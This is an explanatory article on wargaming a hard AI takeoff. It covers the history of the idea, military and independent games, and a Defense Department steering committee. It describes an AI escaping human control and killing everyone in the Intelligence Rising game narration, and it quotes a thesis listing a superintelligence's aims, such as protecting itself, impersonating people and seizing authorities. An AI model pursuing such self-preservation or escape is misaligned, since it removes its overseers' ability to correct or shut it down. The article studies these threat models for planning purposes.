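# Wargaming a hard takeoff of advanced AI: what war colleges and others have tried, and whether it can be done

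## What a hard takeoff is and what military wargames are for

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) rises from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months, too fast for governments, companies or armed forces to adapt while it is happening. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades. A wargame is a model of a conflict or crisis in which human decisions change what happens next. Military schools have used wargames since the nineteenth century to prepare officers for wars nobody has fought yet. Defence colleges, the American research organisation RAND and a few small independent groups have now tried to apply the method to superhuman AI.

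Two other activities have similar names but don't involve a takeoff. Armed forces play many games about ordinary military AI, such as drones or targeting software, and some staffs use language models (AI systems trained on text) to help run games on unrelated subjects, such as a blockade.

### The intelligence explosion

The usual explanation for a hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. The British mathematician Alan Turing came close to the idea in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

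The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind a hard takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good did not mean this mainly as a warning. He called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

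The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the argument at a NASA symposium and added a claim about speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reasoned that people outpace natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of waiting for generations to live and die. Minds that ran such trials much faster would outpace people in the same way, and would build their own successors even faster. He expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. He could offer only analogies for what the world would look like a month or a day afterwards.

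Vinge also distinguished between a "weakly superhuman" mind, which thinks like a person but faster, and a "strongly superhuman" one, which thinks better. He doubted that speed could ever make up the difference, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. The distinction matters for wargames because a game's staff can imitate faster thinking by giving one team more time than the other, but they have no comparable way to imitate a mind with better ideas than anyone in the room.

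The contrast between hard and soft takeoffs came later. According to *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), a soft takeoff lasts years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, like an avalanche or an earthquake. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be hopeful about a hard one, which he thought "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". He listed an innocent experiment and the climax of a military arms race among the possible causes of a hard takeoff.

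The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its fullest treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). He argued that a system improves faster when more skilled effort goes into it and more slowly when further improvement is harder, so a takeoff accelerates once the system supplies most of the effort itself. In a fast takeoff, people would have almost no chance to deliberate, and the result would depend on preparations they had already made. The usual definition of a hard takeoff, "days to months", therefore covers Bostrom's fast class and the quick end of his moderate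 one, though even months are a short time for a legislature or a treaty negotiation.

Good's argument doesn't establish how quickly machine intelligence would grow. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow to a crawl or stop. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later framed this as a question of reinvestment, asking how much more intelligence a system gains by applying its intelligence to its own design. Vinge himself did not regard the transition as certain. He sketched a pessimistic answer in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold gain in computing power yields the same small improvement.

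By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all trying to build AI that could improve itself, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that June that "the takeoff has started". He also predicted that the 2030s would be wildly different from any earlier time, which in Vinge's terms sounds more like a soft takeoff than a hard one.

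### How a wargame works

Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, says a wargame consists of an artificial setting, a simplified conflict, human decisions and their consequences. Bae (2022) starts from that list in *Forging Wargamers* but acknowledges that practitioners still argue over the definition.

In a typical game, the staff divide the players into teams, often Blue for their own side and Red for the opponent, and give each team a role, resources and a briefing. Each turn, every team works out what it knows, makes its decisions and sends its orders to the control team, also called the white cell. The control team then adjudicates, or decides what the orders bring about. It can use a rule book, dice, a computer model or expert judgement. It tells each team only what that team could plausibly see, and the next turn begins. After the game, everyone meets for a debrief, where the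 players explain their choices and learn what the other side was doing.

A tabletop exercise uses little of this apparatus. Players in assigned roles sit and talk, the staff reveal a scenario in stages, and judgement settles most outcomes. The format is cheap to run and can include factors nobody has numbers for, such as a cabinet's nerve. In a computer simulation, programmers write the assumptions into a model that calculates the results, and they can run it thousands of times, with or without human players. James Sterrett of the US Army Command and General Staff College, in his foreword to Bae's collection, complains that players too often can't see how a computer reached a result and so learn nothing from it. In a tabletop exercise players can see the reasoning, but it may be no better than the adjudicator's opinion.

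War colleges, the military schools that teach strategy to senior officers, use games for different purposes. In a teaching game, the faculty already know the lesson, and the game succeeds if the officers make better decisions afterwards. An exploratory game is meant to reveal problems that planners have missed, and a single play can be enough, since one plausible disaster shows that a plan can fail. To test a hypothesis, a staff must play the same game many times with comparable players and change one thing at a time. This is impractical with large games, such as the US armed services' annual games on future warfare. Those typically involve hundreds of military and civilian professionals, according to a 2001 article in a Naval Postgraduate School source list, so no college will run one thirty times to get a decent sample.

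Repeating a game, even well, would not make it a forecast. Rubel (2019) argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that understanding cause and effect helps a commander anticipate events, but that thousands of small accidents also shape a war, and the right decision can still end in defeat. A wargame therefore "can never be truly predictive". Perla wrote in 1986 that wargames were "of little use" for objectively proving or disproving tactical theories, in a passage that Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the US Naval War College's gaming department, quotes in an essay for the Hoover Institution.

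### The interwar games at Newport

Officers who want to show that wargaming works usually point to the Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, between the world wars. William McCarty Little, a navy lieutenant, had introduced gaming there in lectures in 1887, and the faculty made it a regular teaching tool in 1893, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*. In the 1920s and 1930s the college ran more than 100 games on a possible war with Japan, according to Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain*. The class of 1932 spent 304 of its 326 course days on gaming.

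A campaign started on charts. Screens separated the rival commanders, who plotted their fleets on tracing paper while umpires kept a master plot of both. When the fleets met, the players moved to a tiled floor and fought the battle with model ships at a scale of eight inches to 2,000 yards. The 1923 rules ran to 110 pages and covered gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines, aircraft and communications. At the height of the gunnery rules in the 1930s, umpires needed 57 minutes to work out three minutes of fighting, Logel said in the Hoover Institution webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026).

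Students played both sides and tried to outthink a clever enemy. The naval historian Norman Friedman told the same webinar that British games, and he suspected Japanese ones too, were closer to rehearsals, in which the staff carried out their own plan and then asked what might go wrong. CIMSEC is more critical of the Japanese officers and says they used games as evidence for plans their leaders already favoured.

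The results reached ship designers and war planners. When the college was asked whether heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes, it checked the statistics from many small games, found that most torpedoes were still aboard when the ship sank, and advised against them. The most famous result came from one large game in 1933. The American fleet won, as it usually did, by outnumbering the Japanese. But Captain Van Auken, the college's evaluator, found that most of the American battleships had underwater damage and would float only as long as their pumps kept running. The southern Philippines had no dry docks to repair them in, while the Japanese could return to their own yards, so America would lose the war despite winning the battle. According to Friedman in the Hoover Institution webinar, the Chief of Naval Operations read this and abandoned the plan for a direct dash to Manila in favour of the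 step-by-step advance that the navy later carried out.

Chester Nimitz studied at Newport in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war. In *An Address to Naval War College*, Nimitz (1960) made the widely quoted claim that officers had played the war in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise. The familiar version adds "except the kamikaze tactics". The claim needs some discounting, because Sea History (2020) says he was "playing to his audience", and Logel says the college corresponded with the retired admiral to settle the now-familiar wording.

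The games had gaps and errors. American intelligence could not tell the designers how thick Japanese deck armour was, how well Japanese shell fuses worked or how good Japanese torpedoes were. The damage rules left out lucky hits. Admiral William Sims, president of the college after the First World War, used game results to attack the 1922 naval treaty, but he had credited British guns with more power than they had. Friedman says the American fleet did rather better with the right figures.

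It is hard to tell how much the games contributed to victory, because we can't observe how the US Navy would have fought without them. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that their contribution was enormous and perhaps decisive. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he draws a comparison with the Royal Naval College, where students heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game. The Royal Navy's record in the air was generally undistinguished, but the two navies also differed in many other ways. Logel's more modest claim, that the games gave officers "habits of mind" for making decisions under uncertainty with new weapons, is easier to accept.

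Those habits transferred because the practice resembled the war. The designers could estimate ranges, speeds and losses, and their errors were generally wrong values for real quantities, such as a torpedo range set too short in the rule book. The opponent on the other side of the screen was another officer, with human limits and a fleet that took weeks to cross an ocean.

### What a hard takeoff takes away

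The first difficulty in wargaming a hard takeoff is finding numbers for the rules. A designer in 1930 could add an aircraft carrier by giving its planes a range and a chance of hitting, and could later correct both. Breaking Defense, reporting on a 2019 Army workshop, contrasts that with a side that simply gets smarter, for which the rules have no such entry. People disagree about how fast an AI system would improve and what it could do at each stage. If the staff write answers to those questions into the rules, they decide much of the outcome before play begins, as Sims did with his British guns.

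A hard takeoff also removes the human opponent. Even with Japan, Newport did not fully solve the problem of getting players to think like the enemy. In Friedman's account, Americans played the Japanese side as Americans would. The one great surprise that Nimitz admitted was a tactic that a human enemy used and no American player had thought to try. Whoever plays a superintelligent machine must imitate an opponent far less like themselves, and cannot make a move cleverer than they can think of.

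Wargames also give players time to think between moves. In one of the Newport games, the Japanese commander spent several weeks of game time searching the Pacific for the American fleet. Real staffs would have had those weeks too, so the players' pauses to think were realistic. Vinge imagined a confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. At that speed, the machine would have more than a century to think while a crisis committee met for an hour. A control team can stop the clock while the players confer, but the players are then practising with time they would not have in a hard takeoff.

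## What the war colleges themselves have done

### The workshop at Carlisle

In 2019 the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, brought together about two dozen officers and civilian experts to work out how a game could make one side more intelligent than the other. Andrew Hill, the professor who organised the meeting, told them at the start that he was not talking about killer robots. The opponent they had in mind was a state whose army had put an AI in charge of command and control. They were not preparing for a takeoff, but a takeoff game has the same practical problem, and they discussed it in unusual detail.

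The college also wanted a game it could show the Army's leaders. A week before the workshop, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told an audience there that commanders want weapons they can see and use now, and that something untested and intangible like AI is much harder to sell to them. The college's designers were therefore to turn the workshop's ideas into a tabletop exercise or computer simulation within ten months, without new money. If the 2020 game impressed the Army's leaders, they might pay for something larger. "Once they see it, the money will follow," one participant told Breaking Defense. Its reporter, Sydney Freedberg, attended as an invited expert at the Army's expense, and some of the ideas he described were partly his own.

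The meeting lasted two days, according to another guest, the writer Andrew Liptak, in *The [AI]nformation battlespace*. On the first day, small groups took the nine principles of war that the US military teaches, such as mass, surprise and unity of command, and discussed how AI would affect each. They broadly agreed that AI's greatest advantage would be speed in handling information. The discussion also raised doubts about some of the principles. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* describes participants wondering whether an officer who approves a plan he can't understand is still in command, or whether command has passed to the people who set the program's goals. On the second day they turned to the game.

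### How to imitate a better mind

The simplest device was a chess clock that gave the AI team more time for each move, to represent faster thinking. A team with twenty minutes can test its plan far more thoroughly than an opponent with two. But its plans are still the ones that occur to officers with the same schooling as their opponents. The extra time doesn't simulate greater intelligence, a distinction Vinge illustrated with a dog that thinks very fast.

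Extra players represent breadth, the ability to consider many options at once. A team of twelve will usually produce more plans than a team of three, and one member may improve on another's half-formed idea. Crowdsourcing extends this by having the AI team post the board on the internet and choose among hundreds of suggested moves. But the officer reading the list may not be able to tell a brilliant move that no officer would have thought of from the bad ones.

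The umpire imitates superior knowledge by telling the AI team where every piece is now and the other team where the pieces were a turn or two ago. The workshop had in mind software that sifts drone video faster than human analysts can. Human admirals have also had this advantage whenever their codebreakers could read the enemy's signals.

Two other devices represent the AI team's advantage in coordination. The first is a delay on the other side's orders. A human staff needs time to turn a commander's plan into timetables for every unit and supply convoy, so the AI team's pieces move at once while the other side's orders take a turn or two to reach its pieces. The umpire can also give the slower side old information. On turn five, that side sees the positions from turn four and writes orders that its pieces carry out on turn six, when the information is two turns old. The second device, splitting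 up the other side's command posts, has a similar effect. The AI players sit together and talk freely, while the opposing division commander and each of his brigade commanders sit in separate rooms and can communicate only through the umpire.

Stale information, late orders and separate rooms leave the AI team's opponents poorly informed and badly organised, so the AI team can win with a mediocre plan. These handicaps help teach officers what it feels like to fight a faster headquarters, but they do not make the AI team any cleverer.

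Liptak's own group came closer when it suggested letting the players on the AI's side listen to the human team's planning. In its scenario, a special operations team hunts a thief through an East African city that China has wired with cameras. Being overheard could feel very much like facing a mind that predicts you, since every trap the team set would fail. The method imitates prediction quite well but not invention, because the eavesdroppers still have to think of their own reply. The group also gave the human side some ways to fight back, including planting false information for the AI to find.

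The last device was to replace the AI team with real AI. Programs already played games well, and designers could write the simulation so that they could plug in stronger programs as these appeared. Of the workshop's devices, only this one can produce moves no human would think of, and programs had already produced some. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that surprised the masters watching. The poker program Libratus beat professionals with betting habits they had long considered bad play, and people who tried to copy those habits often couldn't make them work.

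Go and poker have fixed rules that determine which moves are legal and who wins. AlphaGo could play unexpected moves, but only legal ones. An AI in a hard takeoff might bribe an official or cut off the power, and a wargame that lists its legal moves in advance leaves such actions out. If the designers allow any move, its success has to be judged by a human adjudicator, who may not be able to follow the reasoning. One expert at the workshop pointed out that an AI could in principle print a proof that its plan was the best available, but the proof would be too long for any human to check.

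Six years later, Hill returned to this problem with Blair in *Alien Oracles* (2025), which argues that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it when he first sees it. Their example is Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 plan to cut his army loose from its supply lines and march deep into enemy territory to take Vicksburg from behind. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of the best generals in the war, expected a disaster, but the plan succeeded. If Sherman had been the umpire in a wargame, Grant would probably have lost. An umpire who rules by experience will tend to reject the moves that a superior mind is supposed to find, but if he accepts whatever the AI team proposes, he has nothing to adjudicate.

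Hill and his co-author suggest adapting an artillery practice to help commanders trust plans they can't understand. Gunners compare firing data calculated independently by different people, and fire only if the results agree. Similarly, a commander could ask several independently built AI systems for a plan and step in when the systems disagree. A wargame's control team could check an AI team's moves the same way. This would work for AI systems of roughly equal ability, but in a hard takeoff one system may be far more capable than the others, and whether they agree would then mean much less.

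The workshop's handicaps also give one side a fixed advantage, which is a limitation only for simulating a takeoff, because in an intelligence explosion the advantage grows. A designer could use the chess clock to increase the AI team's time advantage each turn, but not for many turns. If the AI team starts with twice as much time as its opponents and the ratio doubles every turn, it has 1,024 times as much by turn ten. If it then takes half an hour over its move, the humans have less than two seconds for theirs.

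### What became of the 2020 game

The game doesn't seem to have taken place. Hill left the college for the private sector in 2019, and Liptak wrote the following year that Hill's plans for a series of wargames would not go ahead. This is one participant's statement, and the college does not appear to have announced a cancellation, but no account of a 2020 game has come to light either. Hill was back on the faculty by September 2025.

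Lieutenant Colonel Paul Oh, then a student at the Army War College, wrote a short story for the Modern War Institute at West Point in which a program called AlphaWar commands troops against a staff of hand-picked officers. After a few rounds, the officers' school drops the games because the program moves too fast for them to practise making decisions and nobody can explain its choices in the debrief. The Army then gives the War College nine months to prepare a bigger match, but the story ends before anyone plays it. The story is not evidence of how a real game would go, but it illustrates how an opponent can be too good for officers to learn from.

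The college has since used AI a good deal as a tool in its games. In Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a language model compares the two teams' plans, recommends an outcome and drafts the casualty reports, and the faculty correct its mistakes. War Room (2025), the college's online journal, describes how the game slows down as the crisis gets worse. The first day of play covers six months, the second covers two months and the third covers only 72 hours. A takeoff game would need a similar slowdown, since most of the events would happen in the last days of the scenario.

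Officers at the college have also played with a language model as their adviser. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game in July 2025 in which one team asked a system running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for a plan early in play. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team took half an hour to notice, and even then one player defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the mistake. The evidence is anecdotal, as Wilcox and Metcalf say, and a newer model might well have respected the limits. For a takeoff, the player's deference is more worrying than the model's error, since people would have even more reason to defer to a system that was usually right.

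### Global 21 and the problem of tempo

The Naval War College also ran into the problem of speed, but in a different way. In 2026 it hosted Global 21, a game for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. The game was the largest in the college's history, with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk of the college's wargaming department, describes what went right and wrong, and is mostly about a conflict between computer models and turn-based play. Two of the three had served as the game's director and lead analyst.

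In the college's usual games, play stops between turns, often overnight, while the adjudicators work. Global 21 added a set of simulations called Virtual Wizard, which calculated whether forces could find and track some of the ships at sea. The simulations required details that admirals don't normally decide, such as a ship's exact course and speed or the number of missiles in a salvo. They also required human decisions while they were running. These requirements pushed the staff towards adjudicating continuously, because a pause between turns was no longer enough.

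To solve this, they appointed a few players as Battle Watch officers. The commanders wrote their orders as usual, and the watch officers followed the battle minute by minute and made the small decisions within the commanders' limits. This kept the game moving but made it less clear who had decided what, so several analysts had to separate the commanders' decisions from those the watch officers had made for them while the game was still running.

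The arrangement used in Global 21 would also suit a game about a takeoff, though that was not Global 21's subject. Ministers and generals can't make a decision every few minutes for days on end, and a machine that acts continuously would keep acting between their meetings. They could decide beforehand what a duty officer may do without asking anyone. For instance, the officer might be allowed to cut a data centre's network connection but not to bomb the data centre. A game could then test whether those instructions were any good. Most of the important human decisions would come before the crisis, as they do in Bostrom's account of a fast takeoff.

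The game's nine 20-hour days come to 180 hours, and Vinge thought a hard takeoff might take less than 100. A college that can keep 700 people playing for that long could run at least the human side of Vinge's version in real time.

Computer simulations look less promising for a takeoff game. Compton and colleagues think a simulation is worth using where physics settles the outcome, as it largely does in detecting a ship by radar, and where human adjudicators could not give a credible answer alone. Much of a takeoff would not depend on physics in this way. A model could calculate how long a data centre would run on its backup generators, but not whether the AI had already persuaded an engineer to keep the power on. Compton and colleagues also warn that a simulation can end up determining how a game is designed. If it takes an hour to run, the designers build the turns around that hour, and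 if it accepts orders only in a certain format, the players have to make decisions that fit the format. In a takeoff game, the simulation might have no input for the players' most important moves.

The "super intelligence" tools tested at Global 21 were ordinary AI systems, including language models and a program called MAGE from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. Analysts used them to search the game's records for findings. The tools summarised events well but were poor at judging which events mattered, partly because the notes called the same ship by several different names. The term "super intelligence" probably comes from the White House. President Trump has directed the federal government to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered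 rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. From now on, searching American military documents for "super intelligence" will mostly turn up ordinary software.

### A staff-college thesis

Officers have also written about superintelligence itself. The clearest example is *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a master's thesis by Major Kyle Hopkins at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Hopkins examines how an adversary of the United States could use a superintelligent AI, and concludes that it poses an extreme risk to military operations in the medium term and possibly sooner.

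Hopkins argues that superintelligence could be the sixth great revolution in Western warfare. He says the previous five, from the creation of the modern state to nuclear weapons, each gave an advantage to whoever adopted it first. If a rival controlled superintelligence, the United States could lose its dominant position. Hopkins adds that the earlier advantages were sometimes only temporary, because other states had to adopt the new methods too. The comparison is weakest on this point, because the first nuclear weapons did not improve themselves while other states were building their own. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a state that starts late might never catch up. If it isn't, superintelligence may resemble the earlier revolutions.

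The thesis contains much of what a game designer would need. Hopkins lists thirteen things a superintelligence might do, including designing lesser AI systems, impersonating people in real time, taking over legitimate authorities and raising insurgent forces. The aims he gives it and whoever controls it are to protect themselves, stop or damage rival superintelligences, weaken the great powers and keep increasing its intelligence. A control team could give this material to a Red team almost unchanged. Hopkins instead turned it into a fictional scenario, Operation Daedalus. A scenario's author decides how everybody responds, so the scenario can't show what a real staff would do when the orders stopped making sense. He also concentrates on a superintelligence controlled by an enemy, which is a more familiar problem for a soldier than one that nobody controls.

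A student's thesis does not commit the Army to anything. Other officers and scholars have complained that the institution avoids the subject. In *The Singleton Paradox*, published in a Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson praises the Defense Department's skill with prototypes but asks where it discusses how advanced AI might change war itself.

### The steering committee

Congress has ordered the Department of Defense to set up a committee to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work, though people dispute the exact definition. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. That December, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up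 the committee under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs chair the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

Congress told the committee to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and to assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing it. The committee must also write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, study how such systems would affect commanders, and plan how people would keep the ability to override the systems. It must propose defences against an adversary's use of AGI as well. The section does not mention superintelligence, a sudden takeoff or wargames. None of these duties requires a takeoff game, though an official could probably justify one under several of them.

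The committee must meet at least once every three months, send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, publish the unclassified part and shut down at the end of 2027. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that its busy members may pass the work to subordinates. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to the department asking for a briefing on its plans. At the end of June there was no public sign that the committee existed, although the law doesn't require the department to announce it. None of the committee's work appears to have become public since.

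### Whether any college has published a takeoff game

No war college is known to have published a game about a hard takeoff. The Army's 2019 workshop came closest, but it dealt with an AI that serves a commander. The other activities found in a search are on related subjects. Small Wars Journal reports that the Command and General Staff College used AI tools in a wargame in November 2025. The Naval War College's cyber institute plans to study attacks on data centres in 2027, according to the DVIDS article *U.S. Naval War College's Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute holds multilateral undersea infrastructure wargame*. That work might help someone who had to shut down a runaway AI, but it concerns data centres as targets in an ordinary war.

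No takeoff game has surfaced from the National Defense University, Air University, Marine Corps University, the UK Defence Academy, NATO or the Chinese military academies. This finding is provisional, because a seminar at any of them, especially the Chinese academies, could have spent an afternoon on one without leaving a record that is easy to find. Even the Pentagon has trouble keeping track of its own games. *Midway to Milliseconds*, a case for reform by the advocacy group ARI, describes the department's central archive as full of half-documented exercises with little analytical value.

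Classified games would not appear in public sources. Staffs usually classify a game that draws on real war plans or on intelligence about a rival, and a serious takeoff game would probably need both.

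## Intelligence Rising: a role-playing game of the race to advanced AI

Outside the military, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University have spent years running Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the period just before a takeoff. Players lead governments and technology companies that are competing to build advanced AI. The game takes about four hours and usually ends when somebody builds "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI, such as AGI, that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

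### From free-form role play to fixed rules

The game grew out of a three-person role play that Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. It "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game. For the next two years Avin and his colleagues ran a free-form version. Players chose their own roles, such as president, general, company boss or campaigner, and could try anything they could think of. A facilitator acted as the control team and decided what happened, sometimes using a random number.

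*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 sessions with between 3 and 70 participants. To keep play realistic but not timid, about one move in ten was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. One three-player game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. AGI had also been developed, and the sources who confirmed this put their confidence in its safety at between 25% and 75%.

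Sessions like this were hard to learn much from because the scenarios differed so much that the designers struggled to find patterns, and every outcome depended on the facilitator's own picture of the world. In late summer 2019 the designers spent five days in Oxford writing a structured version. According to CSER, fixing the roles, powers and rules made the sessions more consistent, helped a wider range of people participate fully and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed. When the pandemic forced the game online in 2020, the designers simplified it and gave each team explicit victory conditions.

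The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022. Its other work includes Science 2030, a simulation of the next five years of AI in science, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*.

### How a game works

The game normally has four teams of two or three players. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese. The designers had tried other teams in the free-form games, but found that teams that neither built advanced AI nor governed its builders had few useful moves.

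Each turn covers two years, and a session often covers ten to fourteen years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator works out all the results together. A team may take only two policy actions per turn, so a government dealing with unemployment and an election may have no actions left for AI. An action can be anything the players can describe, such as a tax, a treaty, a blockade or a theft of computer code.

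Each team also divides its research capacity among projects. In the 2019 version this capacity was called "talent", and a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it put into a project. The designers later used the same resource to represent data and computing power as well. Teams can keep their research and policy actions secret, and the facilitator then tells the results only to the players concerned.

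To judge a policy action, the facilitator considers the team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Seizing factories, for example, depends on hard power, and hacking depends on cyber power. Dice rolls decide many of the contests, as well as the American presidential elections held every second turn. The facilitator adjusts the election odds for things like civil unrest or foreign interference.

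Research follows a technology tree like those in computer strategy games. Players must complete early inventions before they can start on later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. Both advance through levels, with radically transformative AI at level four. This can be either an AGI that pursues its own goals or a broad collection of AI services that together can do as much.

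Each advance on the tree unlocks products and capabilities, such as autonomous weapons or software that finds security holes automatically. Many also bring a "concern", such as disinformation or mass unemployment, which lowers global stability until somebody deals with it. Some advances increase a team's research capacity, a mild version of the feedback that Good described. Safety research is also on the tree and uses the same limited capacity as everything else.

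A team that reaches the top has to decide whether to deploy its system. If it does, it rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. Several teams often get there in the same final turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single failure is enough for a bad ending, so the risk rises with each roll. If three teams each had an 80% chance of passing, all three would pass only about half the time. A few games end earlier because one team's cyber power has given it an advantage nobody can overcome.

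Afterwards the facilitator reveals what was secret, and the players discuss what surprised them and dispute any rulings they disagreed with.

### The Paris session

TIME watched 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers play a session in Paris in 2025. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State, one of the game's designers, moderated. An hour into play, with the scenario in 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

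The ruling is easy to defend, because China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan's chip factories alone while it can buy their chips, and an embargo weakens that reason. But another expert could have argued that invading would leave China no better off, since it would probably wreck the factories. An embargo is a free-form policy action, so its effect depended mainly on the moderator's judgement. The players then had to treat his view of Chinese strategy as fact when they made their plans.

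By 2027 the teams' research had brought human-level AI within reach. No team had spent anything on safety that turn. Gruetzemacher warned them that a catastrophe caused by AI was now only a matter of time, if they avoided a war first, and that their best chance was to work together. They kept racing, and later in 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself repeatedly, found security holes that let it escape human control and eventually killed everyone with a new kind of nanotechnology.

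The whole takeoff occurs in that last sentence, which was part of the game's closing narration. No team had to notice that the model was improving itself, decide who had the authority to shut it down or find out that the shutdown had failed. It would be difficult to include these steps in the standard game, because each turn covers two years, which is longer than an entire hard takeoff. The Paris game moved faster and presumably used shorter turns, but the players' part still ended with the decision to deploy. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has built an exercise in which players continue past that point.

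### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the game. It covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. The players included AI company staff, students, insurers and think-tank researchers, and clients paid for roughly half of the games.

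The three facilitators who ran the games were supposed to fill in a form after each one, but did so for only 17 of the 43. They had also written reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had run none of the games, gave the facilitators their own old forms to refresh their memories. Each facilitator then answered three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines and how his own views had changed, and the three sorted the answers into groups together. The findings are therefore what the facilitators remembered and agreed on, and phrases such as "most games" are not based on a count.

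The most consistent pattern was racing. When research was public, the companies almost always competed to advance as quickly as possible. They spent much time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, then neglected it themselves until the last moment. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The designers had noticed similar behavior by 2019, when players kept spending all they could on more advanced technology, even if its value was unclear and the previous advance had caused trouble.

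The losing side could be as dangerous as the leader. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop its rival from reaching the top of the technology tree. The attackers were usually a government and a company from the same country, since the teams tended to form national blocs. The Chinese government and Chinese company teams often sat at one table and planned together without anyone telling them to.

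Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. To test such an agreement, the facilitator may ask each party privately whether it is complying or trying to cheat. Cheating is easier if the parties put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Teams that rushed to draft agreements late in the game did badly, and some of those games ended in cyberattacks or war.

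Cyber power mattered more than many players expected. Early in a game, teams used it to spy on and sabotage one another's research, and later they used it to steal whole systems. One bloc surprisingly often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a team could do everything right for ten years and lose its work in the final turn. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their defences, but an attack could still succeed on a good roll.

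These thefts also produced the game's most sudden jumps in capability, since a team that was far behind could catch up in one turn. The facilitator could also cause a jump by announcing that outsiders had made and published a breakthrough. Neither kind of jump led to a faster one the next turn, as it would in a takeoff, though either might feel to a player like the start of one.

In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly to gain computing power, and seized the factories of TSMC, the leading chipmaker. This set Western companies back considerably and sometimes helped China, if it could get the factories working again. Disruption to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made everybody more suspicious. A war college might find the conflict over Taiwan the most familiar part of the game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it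 rarely decided the outcome.

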